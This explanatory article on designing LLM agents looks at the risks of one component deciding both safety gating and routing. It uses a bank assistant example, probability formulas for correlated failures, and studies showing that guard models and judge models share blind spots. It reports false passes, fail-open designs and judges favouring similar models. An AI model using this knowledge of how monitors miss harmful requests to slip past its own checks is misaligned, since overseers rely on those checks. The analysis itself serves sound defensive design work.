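# Risks of deciding safety and routing in one agent component

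## What does it mean for one component to decide both safety and routing?

Before acting, an AI agent that serves many kinds of requests must decide whether to allow a request and which part of the system should handle it. Some developers build a separate component for each decision. Others have a single language model read the message and make both decisions in one answer. This takes little time and computation, but a single misreading can make both decisions wrong.

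### From a request to an action

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a large language model (LLM) that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, though people have also used the word for other things, including software meant to replace human staff. A tool is an operation that ordinary software performs at the model's request, such as a database lookup, a web search or a bank transfer. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from the AI company Anthropic, describes the loop. The model writes a structured request with the tool's name and the details, the application's code runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then requests another tool or writes its reply. This separation matters for safety because the application's code can block a request instead of running it.

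A router chooses where a request goes. *Workflow for routing*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, describes a pattern in which a model works out the intent of a query and passes it to a specialised tool, workflow or sub-agent (an agent with a narrower job). Each destination open to the router is a lane. A gate is the decision whether a request or an action may proceed, and also the model, written rule or member of staff that makes that decision. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), a safety design for small language models, distinguishes gating, which decides whether a request may enter the system, from routing, which decides which handling policy applies to it.

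A bank's assistant might have four lanes. The information lane answers general questions from the bank's help pages. The account-analysis lane reads the customer's balances and transactions but cannot change anything. The payments lane can move money, and the human-handoff lane passes the conversation to a member of staff. The assistant can also refuse a request. Real banks are close to this. Starling's assistant sets up savings goals and organises bill payments, according to The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025) describes a planned assistant that would break down a payment request, plan it and carry it out.

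Suppose a customer writes, "Pay my electricity bill on Friday." The bank's software collects the message, the conversation so far and facts about the session, such as whether the customer has passed an identity check. A gate decides whether the request may go ahead, and the router picks the payments lane. A model in that lane looks up the bill with one tool, then writes a structured request to the payment tool, naming the electricity company, the amount and the date. No money moves until the payment tool runs, so the bank's code can first check the payee against the customer's saved list, or pause until the customer taps a button to approve. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends pausing for approval before actions with side effects.

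A request can therefore meet more than one gate, and checking the user's input does not replace a check just before money is transferred. OpenAI cautions developers that its checks on user input run only for the first agent in a chain, and advises them to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. A refusal in the chat is not a gate either, since the bank's assistant could decline the request after the transfer has gone out. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) points out that when an agent receives a harmful request together with a web address to fetch, a safe-looking reply does not prove that the model did not use the tool.

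### False passes, false blocks and misroutes

A gate can fail in two ways. It makes a false pass if, for example, it lets through a request to send £4,000 to a new payee even though the customer has not passed the identity check. It makes a false block if, for example, it stops a customer's question about how to report a scam payment because the question contains the word "scam".

A router fails differently, by sending a request to the wrong lane, which is called a misroute. For example, a customer who asks "Can I afford the boiler repair this month?" needs the account-analysis lane, but if the router picks the information lane, the customer gets a general article on household budgets. *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A drug database can answer "What is metformin?", but whether a particular patient can take metformin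 during pregnancy depends on that patient's history, and a chatbot that sends both questions down the same pipeline may give risky advice.

A component can choose the right service for a request and still wrongly let the request proceed. *Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 200 customer-service scenarios reconstructed from request patterns at a real financial institution. The model had the list of services and the current state of each session, but not the rules on what may proceed. It picked the right service in 94% of cases, but let through 96 of the 126 requests that should have been stopped. The number let through is not very surprising without the rules, and it doesn't indicate how a model performs when it has them, but the results show how much accuracy can differ between the two decisions.

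A joint failure is a gate error and a misroute on the same request. A customer writes, "Move my savings into the safe account the caller just gave me." This looks like fraud in progress, and the right response is to stop the transfer and bring in a member of staff. An assistant that lets the request proceed and sends it to the payments lane makes both errors. Counting joint failures takes care because designs differ on what counts as a stop. Cao and colleagues treat handing the customer to a person as a way of not proceeding, alongside rejecting, deferring and asking for clarification. In the bank's assistant, human handoff is a lane, so the same mistake can be counted as a gate error in one study and a misroute in another.

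### Five degrees of coupling

A coupled component is a single component whose output determines both the gate's safety decision and the router's routing decision. Coupling varies in degree across five arrangements, from tightest to loosest.

The tightest way to combine the two decisions is to use a single list of labels. The bank's model reads a message and returns one of five labels: information, account analysis, payments, human handoff or refuse. The label "payments" also gives permission to pay, and no label means "this is a payment request and it must not go ahead". Seo and colleagues propose a list of 21 classes for clinical chatbots, in which the predicted class determines both how cautious to be and which source to consult. Some classes mark a query as unsafe, with separate classes for self-harm, medical crime and attempts to extract the system's hidden instructions. Others mark it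 as safe and sort it by the outside information that an answer needs, such as the patient's records or medical references.

A single call that returns separate fields ties the two decisions together slightly less. The bank's model still produces both answers from one reading of the message, but it records them separately, as "may proceed: no" and "lane: payments". The fields allow every combination, so the bank can see from its log that the model recognised a payment request and also judged it impermissible. Cao and colleagues built a system of this kind as the main comparison for their own design. Its single call received the complete rules, the list of services and the state of the session, and returned the service, the object of the request (usually an exchange-traded fund), the permission and the rules that applied.

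With two calls to the same model, the bank sends the message twice, using one prompt only to decide whether the request may proceed and another only to choose the lane. Neither call receives the other's answer, but a weakness in the model could make both answers wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because of one shared cause. AWS supplies separate prompts of this kind for its agents. An optional pre-processing prompt instructs a model to check whether the user's input is safe to process. A different prompt, reproduced in AWS's *Advanced prompt templates*, lists the available agents and instructs the model to choose one, or to answer "undecidable" if the request is ambiguous or fits none. AWS also lets developers add other categories to the safety prompt, and adding the bank's lanes there would recreate the single label list of a coupled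 component.

Two different models reading the same input share less. The bank might license a guard model that only detects harmful or manipulative text, and train its own classifier to pick the lane. Zhou and colleagues take this approach. Their admission stage combines a list of harmless patterns, a set of rules and Llama Prompt Guard 2, which detects prompt injection (text written to make a model follow someone else's instructions). The stage immediately admits any request that matches the harmless list, and rejects any other request that either the rules or the guard model flags. Only admitted requests reach the classifier, which sorts them by intent. Both models still depend on the customer's words, so a misleading message can mislead both.

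In the loosest arrangement, a model proposes an action and enforcement code decides whether to allow it. This code is ordinary deterministic software that can refuse an action whatever the model proposes. For example, the bank's model reads "Pay my electricity bill on Friday" and proposes the payments lane, with the electricity company as payee. The code then looks up whether the customer has passed the identity check and whether the payee exists, and no wording in the message can change those records. In RouteBR, the system that Cao and colleagues favour, the model's prompt contains neither the rules nor the state of the session. The code applies the first matching rule in a fixed order of priority, so two identically worded requests can end differently because one customer has a permission that the other lacks. If a rule blocks the model's first choice of service, the code does not try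 the second, since that would give the model a way round the rule. If the model's output breaks the required format, the system allows one repair and then stops. Engineers call this failing closed, as opposed to failing open, which means letting requests through when a check breaks.

Safety and routing remain partly coupled even in RouteBR. Its rules take the proposed service as an input, so a misroute can change which rules apply. A request that the model has misread will also proceed if it satisfies every rule. For example, a customer who is moving savings to a fraudster's "safe account" may well have passed the identity check.

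A gate can have more than two outcomes without also deciding routing. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a guard model that sorts each proposed action into execute, ask or refuse, and calls this routing. But the agent chooses the action before the guard sees it, and the guard's decision does not select a route.

### Why teams merge the two jobs

Deciding safety and routing in one model call avoids the cost of a second call and the extra wait for the customer. Seo and colleagues similarly argue that screening a query first and dealing with its information needs afterwards can be inefficient. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, has a question router that also screens out harmful queries. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) cites performance, cost, user experience and scalability in the router's favour.

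How much time a merger saves depends heavily on the model. Seo and colleagues timed a small classifier, trained for the task, at about 0.002 seconds per query. GPT-4o took around one second, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 2 and 13 seconds, depending on how many examples the prompt contained. Newer models will have different timings, but the gap is wide. A second pass through a small classifier adds almost no delay, while one through a large model adds a wait that customers notice. The study did not time a merged classifier against a two-step one, so the inefficiency of the split is still an untested argument.

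Teams can also avoid waiting for the gate by running it alongside the main model. OpenAI's software kit for agents does this by default, but OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools by the time the gate flags a problem. A bank's agent, for example, could already have made a payment.

Cost also affects the choice of model. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests a smaller, faster model for sorting requests by intent and a more capable one for harder judgements, such as whether to approve a refund. A team that combines safety and routing has to pick one model for both. If it picks a model that is only good enough for sorting, that weaker model also makes the harder judgements.

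Another reason for merging the two decisions is that the intent used to route a request also helps to judge its risk. "What is the daily limit for transfers abroad?" and "Send the daily limit abroad" share most of their words, but only the second can lose someone money. *POLAR* (2026) describes a safety gate that sorts requests into those that need no tools, those that only read information and those that change something, such as a payment or a cancellation. OpenAI recommends rating each tool's risk by whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

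That seems right, but it supports giving the gate the request's lane, not combining the gate and the router into one component. The sorting in *POLAR* has its own prompt, and Zhou and colleagues pass the chosen route forward so that later checks can apply the policy for that kind of request.

Merging safety and routing can also make refusals more useful. A component that distinguishes a message about self-harm from one about fraud can respond appropriately to each, and Seo and colleagues want users to receive warnings that explain the specific risk. But merging also requires a longer list of labels. When they trained five small classifiers with 200 examples per class, all five were less accurate on the full 21 classes than on the eight that cover requests for clinical information, by up to six percentage points. Adding labels of any kind makes classification harder, so the drop may not be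 due to the safety labels in particular. Seo and colleagues have not yet examined how errors cascade through a real clinical workflow, where a wrong label would cause harm.

### Routing to tools and routing to models

"Routing" can mean choosing between tools and pipelines, as the bank's router does, or choosing between models. Research on one is often cited for the other. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives examples of both: sending refund requests and technical questions to different processes, and sending easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a more capable model. A bank could do both by routing questions to the information lane and, within that lane, using a small model for questions about opening hours and a stronger one for questions about loan terms.

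A misroute between tools changes what the system can do. For example, a question sent to the payments tool by mistake reaches a part of the system that can move money. A misroute between models mostly changes the quality and price of the answer, though it also changes which model's safety training applies. The safety gate affects model routing when its verdict determines which model answers, as in a fallback, where the system sends a flagged request to a different, usually less capable, model instead of refusing it. If a customer asks how card fraud works and the gate flags the question by mistake, the gate's error becomes a misroute, and the customer gets a weaker answer from a simpler model instead of a refusal.

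## When do gate errors and routing errors become correlated?

A separate gate and router will sometimes both be wrong on the same request by coincidence. If a bank's gate and router are each wrong on 5% of requests, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25% of requests (5% of 5%), or one in 400. The errors are correlated if joint failures happen more or less often than this.

The covariance is the gap between the actual rate of joint failures and the coincidental rate:

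P(both) = P(gate error) × P(misroute) + covariance

P stands for probability. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) derive the equation for any two programs that receive the same inputs. If the covariance is zero, the errors are independent, so a routing error at the bank doesn't make a gate error more or less likely.

The size of the covariance depends on how common the errors are, which makes it hard to compare between systems. The phi coefficient corrects for this:

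phi = covariance ÷ √[P(gate error) × P(no gate error) × P(misroute) × P(no misroute)]

Phi is 0 for independent errors, 1 for errors that fall on the same requests, and negative for errors that coincide less often than they would by chance. It can reach 1 only if both errors are equally common. For example, if the router errs on 7% of requests and the gate errs on 3%, the router must err on some requests that the gate handles correctly.

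Correlation between gate and routing errors can raise the joint error rate much more than it can lower it. If each error rate is 5%, the joint rate is 0.25% when the errors are independent. Correlation can raise it to 5%, a twentyfold increase, or lower it to zero.

### When "refuse" is one of the lanes

Gate errors and routing errors are always correlated when the component picks from a single list of labels, because every gate error is also a misroute. In the bank's list of five labels, "refuse" is the right one for every harmful request, so giving a harmful request any other label is both a false pass and a misroute. Labeling a benign request "refuse" is both a false block and a misroute.

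For example, suppose the bank tests the component on 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and gets these results:

| Outcome | Requests | Gate error | Misroute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request passed | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Benign request refused | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| Benign request sent to the wrong lane | 45 | No | Yes |
| Correct label | 927 | No | No |

Of the 1,000 requests, 28 have gate errors and 73 are misrouted. All 28 requests with gate errors are also misrouted, whereas about two requests would have both errors if the errors were independent (1,000 × 0.028 × 0.073). The phi coefficient is about 0.6, the highest value that these two error rates allow.

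The 28 joint failures follow entirely from the definitions. Any model that made 28 gate errors with this list would also have 28 joint failures, so the figure isn't evidence that the model misreads requests in a way that spoils both decisions. For example, if the model labels "Move my savings into the safe account the caller just gave me" as "payments", it may have correctly identified a request to move money and missed the fraud. With separate fields for permission and lane, the bank could record that as a gate error with the right lane. For the 18 benign requests that the component refused, the bank has no lane to check. If asked for the two answers separately, the model could have got both wrong on anywhere from 0 to 28 requests.

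With the label design, one wrong label can cause both a gate error and a routing error. There is no second answer to check the first against, and the bank can't tell from its log which part of the judgement was wrong.

*chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant that searches internal documents for physicists on the ATLAS experiment at CERN. A single model call sorts each query into one of four intents: a physics question, a question about who holds a role, a dangerous request, or something unclear or out of scope. Only physics questions continue to the search, and the others get a fixed reply. If the model labels a dangerous request as a physics question, it makes a gate error and a routing error together. Both errors also occur if the call crashes on a dangerous request, because the router fails open and sends the query to the search. The developers chose failing open to keep the service available,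 which is easier to defend for an assistant that searches documents than for one that moves money.

Labels can also overlap. AWS Labs' *Prompt Library* includes a sample prompt that sorts messages into categories such as harmful inputs, attempts to manipulate the agent, questions the agent can answer, replies to the agent's questions, and messages with several questions. A customer's reply that contains two questions, one of them harmful, could belong in three of these categories. If the model can return only one label, it could choose one that correctly describes the message's form but doesn't show that part of the message is harmful.

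A longer list of classes allows a routing error without a gate error, but every gate error is still a routing error. For example, the clinical classes that Seo and colleagues propose include several unsafe ones, so a model can confuse self-harm with medical crime and misroute the input while correctly treating it as unsafe.

Chen and colleagues object that even a plain safe-or-unsafe label conflates whether an action is harmful in itself with whether it suits the user's context. A £4,000 transfer, for example, is harmless in itself but wrong for a customer who only asked about transfer limits.

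### Requests that are hard for both

Using separate fields or separate models removes the overlap that the label list creates, but gate and routing errors can still coincide because some requests are hard for almost any system.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analyzed systems in which several teams write programs for the same job and the output is decided by majority vote. Their model covers all the programs that programmers might write for the job, and it defines the difficulty of an input as the proportion of those programs that would fail on it.

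Suppose an input has difficulty d. Two programs chosen at random will both fail on it with probability d × d, because neither choice affects the other. To get the overall joint failure rate, average d² over all the inputs that the system receives. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which measures how much the quantity varies. So:

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

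The first term is the coincidental rate, and the variance is the covariance from the earlier formula. The variance is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

Two coins illustrate the result. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one set of conditions and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so two tails would come up in 25% of cases if the coins were independent. They actually come up in 26%, the average of 16% and 36%. The coins are correlated because the same conditions affect both, even though neither coin influences the other.

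The effect is much larger when a few inputs are very hard. Suppose that 90% of the bank's requests are easy, and that the gate and the router each err on 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because the customer mixes languages or refers vaguely to an earlier message, and each component errs on 41% of those. Each then errs on 5% of requests overall:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%

Within each group the errors are independent, so the joint failure rate is:

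0.9 × (1%)² + 0.1 × (41%)² ≈ 1.7%

The gate and the router both fail on about 1.7% of requests, almost seven times the 0.25% that independence predicts, even if different companies built them. Nearly all of these joint failures come from hard requests. About 82% of misroutes do too, so a misrouted request was probably hard, and the chance of a gate error on it is 34%, compared with 5% for requests overall.

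Better accuracy doesn't make errors independent. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which all programs' failures occur within the same 1% of inputs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of all inputs, and two programs fail together on 0.37%. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only about 0.003%, roughly a hundredth of that rate.

Experiments support the general prediction. In one described by Littlewood and colleagues, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases and found far more simultaneous failures than they would have if the programs had failed independently. However, majority votes among three programs were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. Correlated failures reduce the benefit of a second component, but often leave much of it.

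Eckhardt and Lee's model only partly fits a gate and a router because it concerns programs that do the same job. A request can be hard for one component and easy for the other. "I have a question about my account" is hard to route but obviously safe. "How do thieves get past a card's PIN?" clearly belongs in the information lane, but deciding whether to answer it is harder. The 1.7% figure assumes that the same requests are hard for both components.

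Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption by letting developers use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance then depends on whether inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other, and it can be negative. Suppose the bank's gate errs on 41% of one tenth of requests, its router errs on 41% of a different tenth, and each errs on 1% of everything else. Both error rates are still 5%, but the joint failure rate drops to 0.09%, below the 0.25% expected if the errors were independent.

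So a team that wants fewer joint failures should look for methods with different weaknesses. *SAFESHIELD*, the safety design by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, partly does this. It uses rules and a guard model to decide whether to admit a request. It then routes the request by searching a database for similar ones that the developer has already sorted by intent, and giving the closest matches to a language model. These methods differ, but both depend on the customer's words. Enforcement code that checks customer records differs more from a router that reads messages. Outdated records would cause errors in the code, but there is little reason to expect them on the same requests as the unclear wording that would cause routing errors.

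Assuming a negative covariance would still be unwise. Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2001 that they saw no way to justify this assumption in a real application. Knight and Leveson's experiment produced data with a positive correlation. The correlation was negative in another experiment, in which researchers planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

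Different methods also need to be accurate to reduce joint failures. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies Littlewood and Miller's model to deep learning, and one of its conditions for fewer common failures is that no method is superior to the others. If the bank replaced its gate with one that erred on 40% of requests, joint failures would rise from 1.7% to 2%, even if the new gate's errors were independent of the router's.

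### One misreading, two wrong answers

Even separate safety and routing components can fail together when a request is hard. When one component makes both decisions, they also share the same input, surrounding context and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). If the component misreads a request, it can get both decisions wrong.

For example, suppose a customer writes that a caller from "the fraud team" wants their savings moved today, but the software summarizes the conversation as a general question about fraud before passing it to the model. The model returns "may proceed: yes" and "lane: information", when it should have stopped the request and brought in a member of staff. Both answers make sense given the summary, so checking whether the two fields are consistent would not catch the error.

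Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, provide some evidence about how misreading a request leads to gate errors. They trained models to write a sentence about what the user wants and then judge whether the request is harmful. On two of the three test sets whose errors they examined, 64% and 69% of the errors were harmful requests that the model labelled safe, often when its description followed the request's cover story instead of its underlying aim. A router that relied on the same description would probably misroute these requests too.

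The study didn't count how many errors had this cause, and it didn't test routing. It also shows that a model can describe a request correctly and still judge it wrongly. A later training method corrected 71 mistaken refusals in a test set of real conversations. In six of those cases, the original and retrained models described the user's aim very similarly but reached opposite verdicts, because alarming words had outweighed a correct description in the original model's decision. A model can also misstate the user's aim and still reach the right verdict. The researchers looked for such descriptions and used them in training as examples of what to avoid.

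Developers can remove some of the shared causes without using a second model. *chATLAS* classifies each query before retrieving any documents, so their contents cannot affect the safety decision. But two separate calls to one model still share its weights. Switching one call to a different provider's model may not be enough either. Research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

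One error can also cause the other. In RouteBR, Cao and colleagues apply extra identity and permission requirements to some services, but only after the system has chosen one of them as the main action. If the model picks an unprotected service by mistake, the code never checks those requirements, and a gate error can follow even though the code and the model share no weights.

A shared reading can also make both kinds of error rarer. Ferrao and colleagues found that models that described the user's aim before giving a verdict clearly outperformed models that gave only the verdict. If a coupled component errs on 1% of requests and always makes both errors together, phi is 1 and the joint failure rate is 1%. The separate components in the earlier example had a phi of about 0.3 but failed jointly on 1.7% of requests, so a bank should prefer the coupled component in that comparison, even though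 its errors are perfectly correlated.

### How the lane changes the harm

For given error rates, a higher correlation also means that fewer requests have any error, because more of the errors occur on the same requests. If two components each err on 5% of requests independently, at least one errs on 9.75% of them. If joint failures occur on 1.7% of requests, that figure falls to 8.3%. Whether this is better depends on how bad a joint failure is compared with two errors on separate requests.

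A joint failure is sometimes less harmful than a gate error alone. Suppose the bank defines the right lane as the service a request asks for, whether or not the request may proceed. The scam victim's request to move savings then belongs in the payments lane, though the gate should stop it. If the gate wrongly passes it and the router correctly chooses payments, the customer could lose the money. If the router wrongly chooses the information lane instead, the customer gets an article about savings accounts. The account-analysis lane couldn't move the money either, and a misroute to a member of staff might even expose the scam.

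With a single label list, ten false passes that reach the payments lane and ten that reach the information lane each count as ten joint failures, but the first group is likely to cost customers far more.

Misroutes can also increase harm, for example if a question about how to send £500 reaches the payments lane and starts a transfer. The information lane isn't always the safest place for a false pass. If someone asks how to get round the bank's identity check, the information lane could give them a useful answer, while the payments lane would probably have no payment to make.

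The bank should therefore count the false passes that reach each lane and estimate the typical loss from one in that lane. Multiplying each lane's count by its typical loss and adding up the results measures expected harm better than the joint failure rate alone. The bank should count false blocks separately, because a blocked request never reaches a lane, so misrouting it has no further effect on the customer.

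### Measuring joint failures

To measure the correlation, a team needs a test set that labels every request with whether it may proceed and which lane it belongs in. Harmful requests also need a lane label, based on the service they ask for. If "refuse" is the only correct lane for them, the test will reproduce the correlation that the label list creates. The team also has to decide in advance whether handing a customer to a staff member counts as stopping the request.

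Ferrao and colleagues' dataset is a useful model, although it pairs the harm label with a description of the user's aim instead of a lane. It contains 1,724 human annotations of 1,275 requests. Annotators often disagreed about harm, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers deliberately chose borderline requests, so agreement on ordinary traffic would probably be higher.

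The same annotator wrote the description and chose the harm label, so one misread request may make both labels wrong. A system that answers correctly will then appear to have made two errors at once, which would be counted as a joint failure. It is safer to have different people assign the two labels and to review every apparent joint failure by hand.

The team then has to collect both answers for every request, although some will be missing in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues, for example, route only the requests that their first stage admits, so a tester would have to run the router separately on the rejected ones. A component that returns a single label would need a new output format with two fields. That change may alter the model's behaviour, so the results might not apply to the original version.

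Suppose the bank does all this for 1,000 requests and gets the following counts:

| Requests | Both errors | Gate error only | Misroute only | Neither | Joint failures if independent | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 24 | 26 | 36 | 914 | 3 | 0.41 |
| 100 harmful | 20 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 12 | 0.36 |
| 900 benign | 4 | 16 | 16 | 864 | 0.4 | 0.18 |

Across all 1,000 requests, the gate made 50 errors and the router made 60. If these errors were independent, about three requests would be expected to have both (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.06), but 24 did. The correlation between gate and router errors (phi) is about 0.41. The gate was wrong on 40% of the requests the router got wrong and on less than 3% of those it got right.

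*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for programs written by AI coding agents. The 48 programs came from various combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. A million test cases produced 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

The combined figures can be misleading, however, because harmful requests may be harder for both components. This is Eckhardt and Lee's effect again, with two classes of request instead of individual inputs. Littlewood and colleagues show how to divide the covariance into a part due to differences between classes and a part within them. The bank's results include 21 more joint failures than expected if the errors were independent. About nine of these arise because both error rates are much higher for harmful requests. The other 12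 or so come from errors that coincide within the two classes. These might be due to shared misreadings or to differences in difficulty that the two classes don't capture.

Harmful and benign requests also need separate results because the 30 gate errors on harmful requests are false passes, while the 20 on benign requests are false blocks.

The combined phi also changes with the mix of requests. Test sets often contain a far higher share of harmful requests than real traffic does. If only 1% of the bank's real requests are harmful, and the components behave as they did in the test, phi falls from 0.41 to about 0.23. A team that compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that its system had improved.

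Developers can find out why gate and routing errors coincide by changing one part at a time. RouteBR makes this fairly easy, since its rule checks can be rerun on a stored proposal without calling the model again. After a joint failure, developers could replace the wrong service with the right one and rerun the rules. If the gate error disappears, the misroute caused it. If the gate is itself a model, they could substitute a different model and see whether the joint failures occur on different requests.

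Joint failures are rare in a good system, so small tests give imprecise estimates of how often they happen. Even the count of 24 is uncertain, since another sample of 1,000 requests might plausibly produce 15 or 35. If the gate and the router each erred on 1% of requests, and their errors were independent, they would fail together on about one request in 10,000. A test of 1,000 requests would probably find no joint failures, even if the errors were modestly correlated. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000. To make that claim about joint failures on harmful requests, the bank would need to test about 4,600 harmful requests and find no joint failures.

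## Do models that share training or a prompt fail together in practice?

Even systems built by different people tend to fail on the same inputs. The largest tests of joint failure used ordinary software, but smaller tests of language models show the same pattern.

### Separately written programs

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the experiment with 27 programs mentioned earlier. Students at two American universities worked separately from one specification for an anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Six programs never failed in a million tests, and 23 of the 27 gave the right output more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests.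 Given the programs' individual failure rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests if the failures had been independent.

Using students from two universities did not prevent shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, every fault that programs had in common appeared at both universities. Some were subtle misunderstandings of the problem. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers, as the shared-difficulty model predicts.

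The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Some supporters of the technique criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, the 2026 repeat with AI-written programs, tested whether more variety would help by using five coding tools and three programming languages. In 158 pairs of programs from different tools, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs (55%) they failed on exactly the same test cases. The same was true of 34 of 52 such pairs (65%) from the same tool, so changing the tool made only a modest difference. The most common fault, which many programs shared, was computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for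 the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program, which two better ones can easily outvote, caused more than half of all the single-program failures. The worst trios still failed 419 times, because voting doesn't help when two of the three programs share a fault.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

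*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with results for 71 models, their choices matched 60% of the time. Random choices would match a third of the time, because each question has three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually more options per question, the models' choices matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

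Models from the same company matched more often, by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on Helm. A shared architecture added about eight points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

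These figures apply more directly to routers than to gates. If a bank used a second model to check its router, both might pick the same wrong lane, and the check would miss the error. A gate that answers only yes or no has just one possible wrong answer for each request, so two gates that are both wrong always agree. For gates, the important figure is how often both are wrong, which this measure leaves out.

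Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for a different problem. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so they agree often even if they have no weaknesses in common. The researchers' measure removes the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

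Researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Models also tended to favor answers from similar models. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A bank that asks one model to review another's safety decisions could have the same problem. But the results are correlational, and the similarity measure relies on multiple-choice questions, which differ from the messages customers send to a bank.

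### Changing the model, the prompt or the format

Using two different models reduces the overlap in errors compared with calling one model twice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to make rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Even at 0.59, 30 answers from 30 different models would be worth fewer than two independent ones. Errors were not clearly more alike within a model family than across families.

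Larger models also make highly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Part of this must come from events nobody foresaw, which push everyone's errors in the same direction. But such events affect human forecasters too, and the study gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them.

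Rewording the prompt seems to do very little to make models' errors more independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items, and the panel was worth about two independent votes. Changing the wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output left that number almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. But every judge received the same new prompt each time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two calls use different prompts for different jobs, as a separate gate and router would.

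Changing the output format may help more. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time if they used the same formal language and 22% of the time if they used different ones. On a second set of tasks, the rates were 10% and 6%.

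Lower error correlation between models doesn't necessarily mean many fewer joint failures. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. They used simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

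The covariance formula from the previous section explains why. Suppose two gates each wrongly pass 20% of harmful requests and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will pass about 9.8% of harmful requests:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.36 × (0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 9.8%

Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering each gate's error rate to 15% instead, and leaving the correlation at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%. A bank choosing a second gate should therefore look at its accuracy as well as who made it.

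Gorbett and colleagues also detected some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both label both claims true, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both models label only the false claim true, so it gives a minimum count of shared errors.

### Gates that check an agent's actions

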